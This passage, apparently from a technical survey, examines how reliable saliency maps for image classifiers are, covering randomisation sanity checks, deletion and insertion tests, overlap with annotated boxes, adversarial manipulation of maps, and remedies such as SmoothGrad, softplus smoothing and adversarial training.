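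A single row of pixels can show the effect. Suppose four pixels have a brightness of 0.8, the next four have 0.2, and the filter has the arbitrary weights (2, −1, −2). The filter fits at six positions and gives −0.8, −0.8, 0.4, 1.0, −0.2 and −0.2. ReLU keeps only the two positive results, both at the edge. The gradient of their sum is (0, 0, 2, 1, −3, −2, 0, 0), so the map marks the edge even though the network is untrained.

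The later layers of a deep network add up positive and negative signals according to their weights, which usually disrupts the outline in a plain gradient map. Guided backpropagation prevents much of this cancelling by removing negative signals at every ReLU on the backward pass. For example, suppose an active feature h feeds two units, ReLU(2h) and ReLU(h). The "dog" score is the first unit minus three times the second, and the "cat" score is three times the second minus the first. The gradient with respect to h is 2 − 3 = −1 for "dog" and 3 − 2 = 1 for "cat". Guided backpropagation drops the negative terms and gives 2 for "dog" and 3 for "cat", so the feature appears to support both classes.

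Random weights in the upper layers make little difference for the same reason. About half are positive, so some positive signal usually gets through to any active feature. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) similarly concludes from mathematical analysis that guided backpropagation essentially recovers part of the input image, and that this recovery is unrelated to the network's decision. Guided Grad-CAM gets its fine detail from guided backpropagation, so it has the same weakness.

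### Outlines that come from the picture itself

Integrated gradients and gradient times input keep the outlines because both multiply by the picture. For a random network, the gradient factor is close to noise, so the map is roughly the picture times noise. A black background stays blank because its pixels are zero, and a viewer can still recognise the bird or the digit. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, also found that this multiplication carries the picture's structure into the map and makes maps look similar whatever the model's parameters are.

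An earlier workshop paper by Adebayo and colleagues reported that random and trained networks gave similar maps. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the three inventors of integrated gradients, had already argued in *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks* that the similarity came from how the researchers had processed and compared the maps.

Nearly 80 per cent of the pixels in a typical digit image are black. With a black baseline, integrated gradients assigns those pixels zero for every network, so any two maps agree about them. This can greatly raise the rank correlation between maps. Suppose an image has ten pixels, eight of them black, and the maps from two networks rank the other two in opposite order. If signs are ignored, the eight zeros share the lowest rank in both maps, and the correlation is still 0.98.

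Sundararajan and Taly repeated the comparison on 50 digit images. When they ignored signs and included black pixels, the correlation stayed high as the network became random. When they left out the black pixels, it fell to about 0.4, close to the 0.424 they found between two maps made by multiplying the same picture by unrelated random numbers. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to 0.

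Rescaling also hid that the total of the attributions shrank towards zero as the weights became random. It stretched each heatmap to the full range of colours, so a map with a total near zero looked as strong as one with a large total.

The numbers that integrated gradients produces therefore depend on the weights, but the heatmap may not show this. The later paper by Adebayo and colleagues reports correlations with and without signs, and it describes the same difference between the numbers and how the heatmap looks. Sundararajan and Taly didn't claim to have shown that attribution methods are trustworthy. Users of integrated gradients can avoid some of the problem by copying Sundararajan and Taly's displays, which draw positive and negative attributions separately and print the total below each map.

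### Does the task cause the failure?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that a good method can fail a sanity check because of the images chosen. A digit image contains only the digit, so a correct map for a trained network will mark it, and a map for a random network may well mark it too. The task is a confounder, or common cause, because it determines both what the network learns and which images the researchers test.

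They therefore built tasks in which only part of the image determined the label. In one, the image contained a digit and sometimes an added rectangle or circle. One network was trained to classify the digit and another the added shape, each reaching 99 per cent accuracy. Guided backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second, and both maps differed from the one for a random network. In another task, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label always came from the same group of five classes. The map for a trained network with about 77 per cent accuracy highlighted only the espresso, while the map for a random network covered both photographs.

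Guided backpropagation is therefore sometimes sensitive to what a network has learned. But Yona and Greenfeld based this on example maps that they judged by eye, and the original result still stands for ordinary photographs. For these, guided backpropagation may produce much the same map from a trained network as from a random one, so a user can't tell from the map which network produced it. Their broader conclusion matters more for choosing a method. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both passed on their tasks, so the requirement may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

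### Randomising from the top, and the advantage of noise

Another objection is that randomising from the top layer down leaves the lower layers intact until the last stages. If those layers don't respond to a patch of plain grass, no layer above them can, so a faithful map should leave the grass blank both before and after the upper layers are randomised. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that a faithful map can change only a limited amount under this test.

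They also proved that strong activations tend to dominate the output of a unit with random weights. For example, suppose a unit has two groups with the same number of inputs, and the inputs in one group are ten times as strong. When the strong group's weighted total is positive, the weak group's total exceeds it only about 3 per cent of the time. Many networks also have skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores stayed clearly correlated with the original ones, so a completely different map would have misrepresented that network.

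The test also favours noisy methods. SSIM and rank correlation are close to zero for unrelated maps, so a program that returned new random numbers each time, without using the network, would get an almost perfect score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks vary so erratically from pixel to pixel that they resemble noise, which may partly explain why they do well on the test.

Binder and colleagues compared the randomisation test with an occlusion test on 1,000 photographs. For the occlusion test, they replaced the highest-ranked regions with blurred copies and tracked how the class probability fell. Guided backpropagation did worse than plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients on the randomisation test, but substantially better than all three on the occlusion test. Binder and colleagues recommend using randomisation only to check whether the weights affect the map at all,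 not to rank the methods that pass. Their arguments explain why a faithful map might change only partly, but not why it would stay the same when every layer is random, as guided backpropagation's map did in the original experiment.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) revised the test in two ways in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. One version reduces noise by averaging each method's maps over 50 slightly altered copies of the picture before comparing them. With this averaging, gradient-based methods looked less sensitive to the weights, while guided backpropagation's score barely changed. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. If the averaging removes most of the noise, noise explains only a small part of the difference between methods.

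The other version compares the entropy of the two maps instead of comparing the maps directly. It sorts each map's attributions into bins by value and computes the entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of pixels in bin i. Entropy is highest when the pixels are spread evenly over the bins. The score is the relative rise in entropy once every layer is random. Suppose the trained network's map has shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 in four bins. Its entropy is 0.940. If the random network's map has a quarter of its pixels in each bin, its entropy is 1.386 and the score is (1.386 − 0.940)/0.940, or about 0.47.

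Hedström and colleagues tested ten methods in this way, and none was best on every combination of network and dataset. However, the score can't detect changes in where attributions are, because a histogram doesn't record locations. If randomisation moved every attribution to a different pixel without changing its value, the score would be 0 even though the map had changed completely.

A failed randomisation test is therefore more informative than a pass. If a map doesn't change when all the learned weights are replaced with random ones, it can't explain what the network learned about that picture. A pass shows only that the map depends on the weights, possibly in the wrong way. Grad-CAM passes, yet it highlighted the strip that Taimeskhanov and colleagues had prevented their modified VGG-16 from using. A gradient map flipped from left to right would also pass.

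### Deletion and insertion curves

Tests that change the picture leave the trained network unchanged, so they give more direct evidence of what it relied on. The most common are deletion and insertion, which Petsiuk and colleagues popularised in 2018 and Poolpol and colleagues used on breast scans. In the deletion test, a program removes patches from the picture, starting with the highest-ranked. In the insertion test, it restores them in the same order to an empty or blurred picture. The program runs the classifier after each step and plots the class probability against the share of patches removed or restored, from 0 to 1. The score is the area under this curve. A good map should have a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

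Suppose a photograph has four patches: a dog's face, its body, grass and sky. The classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.1 when all four are hidden. Revealing the face adds 0.5, revealing the body adds 0.3, and revealing the grass or sky adds nothing. Map A ranks the patches as face, body, grass, sky, and map B ranks them as grass, face, body, sky.

| Test | Start | 1 patch | 2 patches | 3 patches | 4 patches | Area |
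|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, map A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.275 |
| Deletion, map B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.475 |
| Insertion, map A | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.725 |
| Insertion, map B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.525 |

Map A wins both tests. They have to agree here, because each patch contributes a fixed amount whatever else is visible.

Insertion and deletion scores can disagree when either of two patches is enough evidence for the class, because insertion measures how early a map ranks the first of them and deletion measures how early it has ranked both. Suppose that the face or the body alone gives a probability of 0.9. A map that ranks the face first, then grass, sky and body, has the same insertion score as map A, 0.8, because the probability reaches its maximum as soon as the face appears. But the probability falls only when both the face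 and the body are gone, so the deletion score is 0.4 for map A and 0.8 for the other map.

### A sharper map that scored worse

Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition*, used these tests on a small network that recognises 38 hand signs. They also used two scores from the Grad-CAM++ paper. For these, a program multiplies the picture by its heatmap, so that only the highlighted parts stay bright, and runs the classifier again. Average drop is the percentage of its confidence that the classifier loses, and the other score is the share of pictures for which confidence rises. The results for 200 test images were:

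| Score | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.081 | 0.110 | 0.211 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.888 | 0.774 | 0.605 |
| Average drop (lower is better) | 53.71% | 97.40% | – |
| Confidence rose (higher is better) | 7.50% | 0.50% | – |

The Grad-CAM++ maps were compact and confined to the fingers, while the Grad-CAM maps covered the whole hand and a little beyond it. Most people would probably prefer the sharper Grad-CAM++ maps. Ahmed and Syfullah attribute the result to the network using evidence from the whole hand, which the Grad-CAM++ maps leave out.

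The gap in average drop probably overstates the difference between the methods. Masking an image with a compact heatmap hides more of it than masking with a broad one, so the classifier's confidence tends to fall further, regardless of how well the heatmap ranks the pixels. A uniform heatmap that highlighted everything would have an average drop of zero. Grad-CAM also did better on deletion and insertion, which depend only on the ranking, though by a smaller margin. These two scores are better evidence for Ahmed and Syfullah's explanation than average drop is.

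Their comparison with a random order is less convincing as evidence that the network relied on the highlighted region. Random deletion scatters small changes over the whole picture, while deletion guided by a saliency map removes one connected area. A blob placed over the hand without using the network might also do much better than the random order.

They also ran a randomisation test. After they randomised the network's final stage and classifier, the Grad-CAM maps became nearly uniform. This rules out the possibility that Grad-CAM was only detecting edges in the image, but it doesn't show that the original maps marked the right evidence.

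### Pictures unlike any in the training data

Deletion, insertion and average drop all use damaged pictures. A photograph with patches blacked out is unlike anything in a normal training set, so the classifier's confidence may fall because the picture is strange rather than because the missing patches contained evidence. Binder and colleagues note that randomisation tests have a similar flaw, since they replace a realistic model with an implausible one.

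In 2018, Hooker and colleagues proposed a test named ROAR (remove and retrain). As *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) describes it, researchers remove a chosen share of the highest-ranked pixels from the training images and train new classifiers on what is left, so that holes are a normal part of the training data. If the maps identified the important pixels, accuracy should drop sharply as the share increases. According to Poolpol and colleagues, ROAR showed that several attribution methods did little better than a random ranking.

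That result is weaker evidence against the maps than it appears, because the retrained classifier isn't the one the map explains. Suppose a hospital's marker and the texture of the lung both predict the label, and the original network relies only on the marker. A faithful map would rank the marker first. After the researchers remove it, a new network can learn the texture and be just as accurate, so ROAR would give the faithful map a poor score. ROAR measures how much information about the label the remaining pixels contain, not which pixels the original network used.

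Another problem is that holes filled with a fixed colour can reveal the class by their shape. A grey patch in the outline of a dog, for example, is still recognisable. Poolpol and colleagues report that later work found fixed-value filling could confound the results. This led to ROAD (remove and debias), which fills the gaps with more realistic values, estimated from the surrounding pixels, and makes retraining unnecessary. But realistic values can also restore the removed evidence, since the estimate for a missing patch of fur will resemble fur if the surrounding pixels show it.

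The effect of the filling was large in Poolpol and colleagues' own study. Besides blocking patches in the attention step and painting them black, they tried white patches and patches of the lowest brightness in the scan. Gradient Attention Rollout, one of the methods they tested, combines a transformer's attention values across layers with gradients. The deletion scores for it, Grad-CAM and a random order were:

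| How they removed patches | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 |
| Lowest brightness in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 |
| Blocked in the attention step | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

Filling patches with black did not separate the maps from a random order, probably because the "black" value was far below any brightness in the test scans. Filling them with the scan's lowest brightness gave a clear separation. The choice of filling had little effect on which of the two leading methods won. They changed places between rows but never differed by more than 0.01, which is well within the statistical uncertainty.

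Poolpol and colleagues identified another pitfall in comparing types of map. Maps made only from attention values are the same for every class, while Grad-CAM explains a particular class. To make the comparison fairer, they built a version of Grad-CAM that averages over all the classes. It had a deletion score of 0.475, worse than the 0.407 for a map made from the last layer's attention. Grad-CAM's apparent advantage over attention maps came largely from using information about which class to explain.

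### Overlap with a human-drawn box

Many studies compare the map with a box or outline that a person has drawn around the object, which requires no change to the model or the picture. A common score divides the area that the box and the highlighted region share by the total area they cover. If a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful map will highlight the water and score worse than an unfaithful map that highlights the boat. A low score could therefore come from the classifier or from the saliency method, and a high score could come from two errors that cancel.

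Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, measured overlap for 11 networks and five saliency methods on chest X-rays and photographs of pets. In most comparisons, larger networks did not score higher than smaller ones from the same family. Pretraining on a large dataset usually made the classifiers more accurate and their maps more dependent on the learned weights, but it didn't consistently improve the overlap.

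Some of Cedro and Chlebus's models predicted well even though almost none of the attribution fell inside the annotated region. They suggest that accuracy alone may not reveal whether a model uses that region. This pattern would appear if the model had learned a shortcut, but also if the model was sound and the map failed to reflect it.

The second possibility is realistic because of how they applied Grad-CAM to the vision transformers. They took the activations from a point after the last attention step, where Grad-CAM gives a blank map if the classifier uses only the class token. A poor overlap would then reflect where Grad-CAM was applied, not what the transformer had learned.

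The outlines also differed in size, covering 29.7 per cent of the picture on average for pets but only 1.4 per cent for X-rays of collapsed lungs. One of the study's scores compares the highest-ranked pixels with the outline. A random ranking would put about 30 per cent of those pixels inside the outline for pets and about 1 per cent for collapsed lungs, so a score near zero means much less for the X-rays.

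Overlap is more informative when researchers control what the model has to use. In Yona and Greenfeld's task with digits and added shapes, a network could identify the shape accurately only by using the part of the image that contained it, so the shape was a reasonable standard for judging the map. A planted backdoor trigger can serve the same purpose.

### Agreement between the metrics

Methods often rank differently on different metrics. Guided backpropagation failed the randomisation test but did well in Binder and colleagues' occlusion test. In Draelos and Carin's networks, Grad-CAM's maps overlapped slightly better with outlines than HiResCAM's did, although HiResCAM was the exact method for those networks.

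Even with deletion and insertion, which use the same ranking, one score can improve while the other worsens. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, search for the regions that best preserve the classifier's output when everything else is hidden. On photographs that a ResNet-101 classified correctly, a simpler search that adds one region at a time scored 0.8407 for insertion and 0.1301 for deletion. Starting that search from a good set of regions improved insertion to 0.8478 but worsened deletion to 0.1420. With another network and a faster search, a different starting procedure improved insertion from 0.5691 to 0.6688 but worsened deletion from 0.0500 to 0.0783.

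This is expected when patches can replace one another, as the face and body did in the dog example. The search looks for a small set of regions sufficient for the class, which is close to what insertion measures, and it isn't designed to find the remaining evidence early. Insertion is more useful for checking whether a hospital's marker alone could produce a diagnosis, and deletion for checking whether the model would still give the diagnosis without it.

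Agreement between metrics is reassuring only if they can fail in different ways. In the sign-language study, all four scores favoured Grad-CAM over Grad-CAM++, but each came from hiding parts of the image, so if the classifier responded unusually to hidden areas, that could have affected all four.

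## How small changes to an image can change its map

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) showed in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* that two photographs can have very different saliency maps even when they look identical and a classifier gives them the same label with nearly the same confidence.

"Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile" tested plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, had classified correctly. It altered each photograph too slightly for a person to notice, kept the label the same, and compared the maps before and after. In one example, SqueezeNet labelled both versions of a photograph "trailer truck", but the highlighted area moved from the truck to a cloud above it with all three methods.

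As a control, the researchers randomly raised or lowered every pixel by a fixed amount. When this amount was 8, presumably on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, the maps from before and after the change shared, for every method, on average less than 30 per cent of their 1,000 highest-ranked pixels. Changes chosen to alter the map reduced both this overlap and the rank correlation between the maps much more than random changes did.

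Random noise changes the maps less than the figure suggests. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, two unrelated rankings would share only about 2 per cent of their top 1,000 pixels by chance, and a pixel can drop out of the top 1,000 because its neighbour has replaced it. Ghorbani and colleagues report that random noise left the overall shape of the maps largely intact. Individual pixels in a map are therefore weak evidence even when nobody has tampered with the image, but the highlighted region as a whole is vulnerable mainly to deliberate changes.

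Integrated gradients was the most robust of the three methods. Maps were also more stable on CIFAR-10, a dataset of photographs only 32 pixels wide, sorted into ten classes, than on ImageNet.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further by making maps match a target of their choice. An almost invisible change to a photograph of a dog gave it the map of a cat photograph, and another change produced a map that spelled out "this explanation was manipulated". They tested six methods, including integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, on 100 photographs each with the network VGG-16. Every predicted label stayed the same, and the median change in the network's output was around 0.001. Three other networks gave comparable results. They changed only the images, whereas Kindermans and colleagues also adjusted a network's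 biases to cancel the constant shift they had added.

### A ripple in the score

A score can stay almost constant while its gradient changes a great deal. Suppose a network has one input, x, and its score is x plus a small ripple:

F(x) = x + 0.01 × sin(1000x)

The ripple never changes the score by more than 0.01, but its gradient, 10 × cos(1000x), runs from −10 to 10, so the gradient of the whole score runs from −9 to 11. Moving x from 0 to 0.0031 takes the gradient from 11 to about −9 while raising the score by only 0.003. If x is a brightness between 0 and 1, that change in x is less than one of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

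When F has only one input variable, the ripple barely changes the integrated gradients attribution. Completeness means that the attribution equals F(x) − F(x′). The ripple changes each of those outputs by at most 0.01, so it changes the attribution by at most 0.02.

When an image has more than one pixel, completeness constrains only the sum of the attributions. For example, an image might have two pixels, a and b, with the score (a + b)/2 + 0.01 × sin(1000(a − b)) and a black baseline. The table compares two such images that differ by 0.0031 in b.

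| Image (a, b) | Score | Gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.000 | 10.5, −9.5 | 10.5, −9.5 |
| (1, 0.9969) | 0.998 | −9.5, 10.5 | 0.5, 0.498 |

In the first image, both pixels brighten together along the path, so a − b stays at 0 and the ripple keeps its steepest slope the whole way. In the second, the path crosses half a wave of the ripple, so the positive and negative slopes cancel. In both images, the attributions add up exactly to the score.

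This ripple is artificial, but real networks have something like it. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) followed the gradient entries of one pixel along a short line of images that looked the same and that the network classified correctly. The entries fluctuated sharply. One reason is that a ReLU network's score is made of linear pieces, and the gradient jumps where they meet.

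Ghorbani and colleagues explain the effect with second derivatives, which measure how fast the gradient changes. For a small change δ to the image, the gradient changes by approximately H × δ, where H is the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives. A linear model's second derivatives are all zero, so its gradient map doesn't change. In a curved model with many inputs, tiny changes to thousands of pixels can add up to a large change in the gradient. This fits the finding that maps changed less for small CIFAR-10 images.

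Tiny changes to an image can also add up to change a classifier's label. In a model with only one unit, the direction that changes the gradient most also changes the score most, so a change in the map would come with a change in the score. Ghorbani and colleagues showed that these two directions can be perpendicular in deeper networks, so the map can change even when the prediction stays the same.

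### How curvature limits the change

Dombrowski and colleagues explain the cause geometrically. On a hiking map, a contour line joins points of equal height, and the steepest way uphill is at right angles to it. A walker who follows the contour stays at the same height, but the uphill direction turns as the contour bends. Similarly, images with a given score form a surface, and the gradient at each image is perpendicular to that surface. Changing an image along this surface can therefore turn its gradient without changing its score.

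The gradient can turn further where the surface bends more sharply. A step of 0.1 along a circular contour turns the uphill direction by about half a degree if the circle's radius is 10, and by 57 degrees if it is 0.1. The turn, in radians, is the length of the step times the curvature, which for a circle is 1 divided by its radius.

Their theorem extends this to networks. If the gradient map is rescaled to length 1, then

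change in the map ≤ λ × d ≤ β × C × d

Here d is the distance between the two images measured along the surface, λ is the largest curvature in the neighbourhood, and C is a constant that depends on the network's weights. The theorem assumes the network uses softplus, a smooth substitute for ReLU, and β measures how sharply softplus bends. As β grows, softplus approaches ReLU, and the limit on the change disappears. The distance along the surface can also be much greater than the straight-line distance, so two images that look the same may be far apart along the surface.

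The theorem gives only an upper limit, so low curvature guarantees a stable gradient map, but high curvature does not necessarily make the map unstable. Dombrowski and colleagues proved the theorem only for gradients. They expect something similar to hold for methods such as layer-wise relevance propagation because their experiments showed the same pattern.

### Is the map wrong, or the model?

An unstable map may still be accurate, because the model itself may be unstable. Ghorbani and colleagues interpret their own results this way. They argue that the gradient correctly measures sensitivity at the exact image it is given, both before and after the change, and that the difference comes from the network. *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* (2022) similarly argues that attributions need to be stable only where the model is, since an explanation should reflect what the model does and not what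 its user expects. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) takes the opposite view, that an explanation is valid around a point only if it stays roughly constant nearby.

Which view is right depends partly on the size of the changes that the map is supposed to describe. In the one-input ripple example, the gradient at x = 0 is 11, and the average slope over the surrounding area is 1. Either number can serve to predict how much the score will change when x increases:

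| Increase in x | Actual change in score | Predicted from the gradient, 11 | Predicted from the average slope, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0011 | 0.0011 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

The gradient accurately predicts the effect of the tiny step, but its prediction for the larger one is off by a factor of more than ten. Someone who asks which parts of a photograph led to the label "truck" is asking about large changes, such as removing the truck. The ripple is noise for that purpose, even though it is a real property of the model.

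Occlusion shows the same thing in the two-pixel example. Painting either pixel black lowers the score by about 0.5 in both images, so at that scale the model treats the two images alike. Integrated gradients, however, assigns the first pixel 10.5 in one image and 0.5 in the other. An occlusion test on the truck and the cloud, before and after the change, would help show whether SqueezeNet had started to rely on the cloud or only the map had changed.

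The defence of unstable maps also has a limit. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, use a map to predict how the output will change when part of the image changes, and call the prediction's average squared error the map's infidelity. They prove that if a map varies much more than the model's output does around some image, its infidelity must be large somewhere nearby. At least for someone who wants to predict the effect of large changes, an unstable map is therefore defensible only to the extent that the output is unstable too, and the output hardly changed in the experiments of Ghorbani and Dombrowski.

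Stability alone does not make a map useful. Yeh and colleagues point out that a method that produces the same map for every picture is as stable as possible, but its map explains nothing.

Baniecki and Biecek (2023) write in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* that researchers still disagree about whether repairing the explanation method or repairing the model is more effective.

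### Smoothing the map

SmoothGrad, the method that Smilkov and colleagues proposed, adds random noise to the picture many times, computes a map for each noisy copy, and averages the maps:

smoothed map = (1/n) × Σ M(x + noise)

M is the original method, often the plain gradient, and n is the number of copies. They judged the results by eye and preferred noise with a standard deviation of 10 to 20 per cent of the brightness range. Increasing n beyond 50 made little visible difference.

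In the one-input ripple example, noise of this size spreads the copies over many waves, so the ripple's slopes cancel and the average slope approaches 1. With 50 copies, the average is typically still off by about 1, which is as large as the slope itself but much smaller than the original swing of 10. Noise of 10 per cent is plainly visible in a photograph, so the smoothed map describes how the network behaves on grainy pictures as well as on the clean one.

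Yeh and colleagues measured this effect with a sensitivity score, which is the largest change in the map when the image changes slightly. They also measured infidelity by removing square patches. Lower scores are better on both measures.

| Dataset | Method | Sensitivity, without and with averaging | Infidelity, without and with averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Gradient × input | 0.56, 0.28 | 2.38, 1.89 |
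| Handwritten digits | Integrated gradients | 0.47, 0.26 | 1.88, 1.72 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gradient × input | 1.15, 1.15 | 15.99, 13.94 |
| CIFAR-10 | Integrated gradients | 1.08, 0.90 | 16.03, 15.90 |
| ImageNet | Gradient × input | 1.16, 0.59 | 0.25, 0.24 |
| ImageNet | Integrated gradients | 0.93, 0.48 | 0.24, 0.23 |

Averaging never made either score worse. On ImageNet it halved the sensitivity but barely improved the fidelity. It also did little to help people read the maps. Yeh and colleagues trained networks to rely on either a photograph or its caption, then asked 16 people to tell from a map which one a network had used. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time, and people were right 47 per cent of the time with plain gradients and 50 per cent with SmoothGrad.

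Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, seem to contradict these results. They prove that smoothing makes maps more stable but can make them less faithful, and that this trade-off exists for any model. The table of step sizes suggests that both findings can be true, because a smoothed map can be better for large changes and worse for tiny ones. Yeh and colleagues tested large changes, and according to their theorem, smoothing reduces infidelity only under certain conditions, such as when the map varies much more than the output.

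With enough copies, SmoothGrad gives the exact gradient of a blurred score, which is the original score averaged over the noise. Its map is therefore correct for a slightly different model. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) calls the resulting distortion an "explanation gap" and counts Grad-CAM among the methods that smooth in this way.

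Dombrowski and colleagues replace each ReLU with softplus, (1/β) × log(1 + e^(βx)), when computing the map, but leave the classifier that makes the prediction unchanged. The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0. With β = 1, the slope of softplus rises only from 0.475 at x = −0.1 to 0.525 at x = 0.1, so a small change in the input hardly affects the gradient. Values of β around 1 worked well. Lowering β restored the original maps of manipulated images, and the smoothed maps were also much harder to manipulate directly. For a network with one layer, they proved that using softplus is equivalent to SmoothGrad with infinitely many copies. The softplus method needs only one forward and one backward pass, whereas SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50.

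Dombrowski and colleagues noticed that low values of β make gradient maps look more like those of guided backpropagation, which barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's weights. A smoothed map could be hard to manipulate partly because it depends less on what the network has learned, so researchers should apply the randomisation test to it as well.

Another option is to average maps from different methods. Baniecki and Biecek describe an experiment in which a change aimed at guided backpropagation had much less effect on the average of several methods. However, an average that mixes measures of sensitivity with measures of contribution has no clear meaning.

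### Training a steadier network

Adversarial training changes the model rather than the way the map is computed. During training, the network classifies images altered slightly to cause mistakes, so it learns to give the same answer when an image changes slightly. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) reports that the gradient maps of such networks follow the structures in the picture much more closely, and argues that this is true of robust networks in general. These maps are more plausible, and Yeh and colleagues found that adversarial training also lowered the infidelity and sensitivity of gradient maps. Tan and Tian prove that the stability of a map depends on the stability of the model, so a robust model automatically produces stable maps.

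Training a model to be robust to altered images can make it less accurate on ordinary ones. In *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with increasing emphasis on robustness. Accuracy on altered images rose from 0 to 35 per cent, while accuracy on ordinary images fell from 79 to 60 per cent.

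Chen and colleagues also tried to push the map of each test image towards that of another. With the most robust network, the map both started and ended almost twice as far from the target as with the ordinary one. They count the greater final distance as greater robustness. But by their figures, the manipulation closed 40 per cent of the initial distance in the ordinary network and 38 per cent in the most robust one, so in relative terms adversarial training made little difference.

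Chen and colleagues added a training term that affected how easily the maps could be changed but not the network's accuracy on altered images. A network can give an image the same label after a small alteration even if its gradient changes direction sharply, so the maps must be tested separately from accuracy under attack. In *Training for Stable Explanation for Free*, Chen, Guo and colleagues object to adversarial training because it takes a lot of computation and may lead to an arms race. They propose training networks directly to keep the highest-ranked features stable.

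*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) combines adversarial training with smoothing inside the network. After the first block of layers, the network blurs each feature map slightly, mixes the blurred maps with learned weights, and adds the result to the original feature maps. This smoothing is part of the classifier during both training and use, so the saliency map explains the network that makes the prediction.

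On images of clothing, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette (a ten-class subset of ImageNet), they compared ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training combined with the blur. When they added random noise to the images without changing the label, ordinary networks had the least stable maps on all three datasets. Adversarial training made the maps steadier, and adding the blur improved them further.

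A second measure, relative output stability, divides the relative change in the map by the change in the class scores and takes the largest result near each image. A high value means the map changed a lot while the scores changed little. Bhusal and colleagues measured faithfulness with the ROAD removal test.

| Dataset | Measure | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with blur |
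|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Output stability, gradient (lower is better) | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| Clothing | Output stability, integrated gradients | 7.26 | 9.19 | 8.56 |
| Clothing | Faithfulness, gradient (higher is better) | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Clothing | Faithfulness, integrated gradients | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | Output stability, gradient | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| CIFAR-10 | Output stability, integrated gradients | 4.25 | 4.48 | 4.36 |
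| CIFAR-10 | Faithfulness, gradient | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| CIFAR-10 | Faithfulness, integrated gradients | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| ImageNette | Output stability, gradient | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
| ImageNette | Output stability, integrated gradients | 5.56 | 5.60 | 5.57 |
| ImageNette | Faithfulness, gradient | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| ImageNette | Faithfulness, integrated gradients | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.38 |

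Adversarial training made output stability worse in every case, and the blur recovered only part of the loss. (For integrated gradients on CIFAR-10, the paper also gives a value of 4.16 with the blur, which would be better than ordinary training.) Bhusal and colleagues see the lower stability as a hidden drawback of adversarial training, but it may partly reflect the measure, which divides the change in the map by the change in the class scores. If a map changes by 10 per cent while the scores change by 0.5, the result is 0.2. If a steadier network's map changes by 6 per cent while its scores change by 0.2, the result is 0.3, which is worse even though the map changed less.

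Bhusal and colleagues' conclusion that the blur preserves faithfulness holds for gradients, but integrated gradients became slightly less faithful on two of the three datasets. The bigger drawback was a drop in accuracy on unaltered images, from 90.9 to 80.8 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 96.3 to 66.6 per cent on ImageNette. On ImageNette, adversarial training accounted for 25.5 points of that drop and the blur for 4.2. The researchers tested only convolutional networks of moderate size, so the results may not carry over to transformers.

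They also showed gradient maps to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision, without saying which network had produced them. The students rated their trust in the classification on a scale of 1 to 5, and the ratings averaged 2.02 for ordinary training, 3.08 for adversarial training and 3.14 for the combination. The images came from the clothing and CIFAR-10 datasets, and the ordinary network was about ten percentage points more accurate than the other two on both.

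## What can be inferred from a map about the model's reasoning

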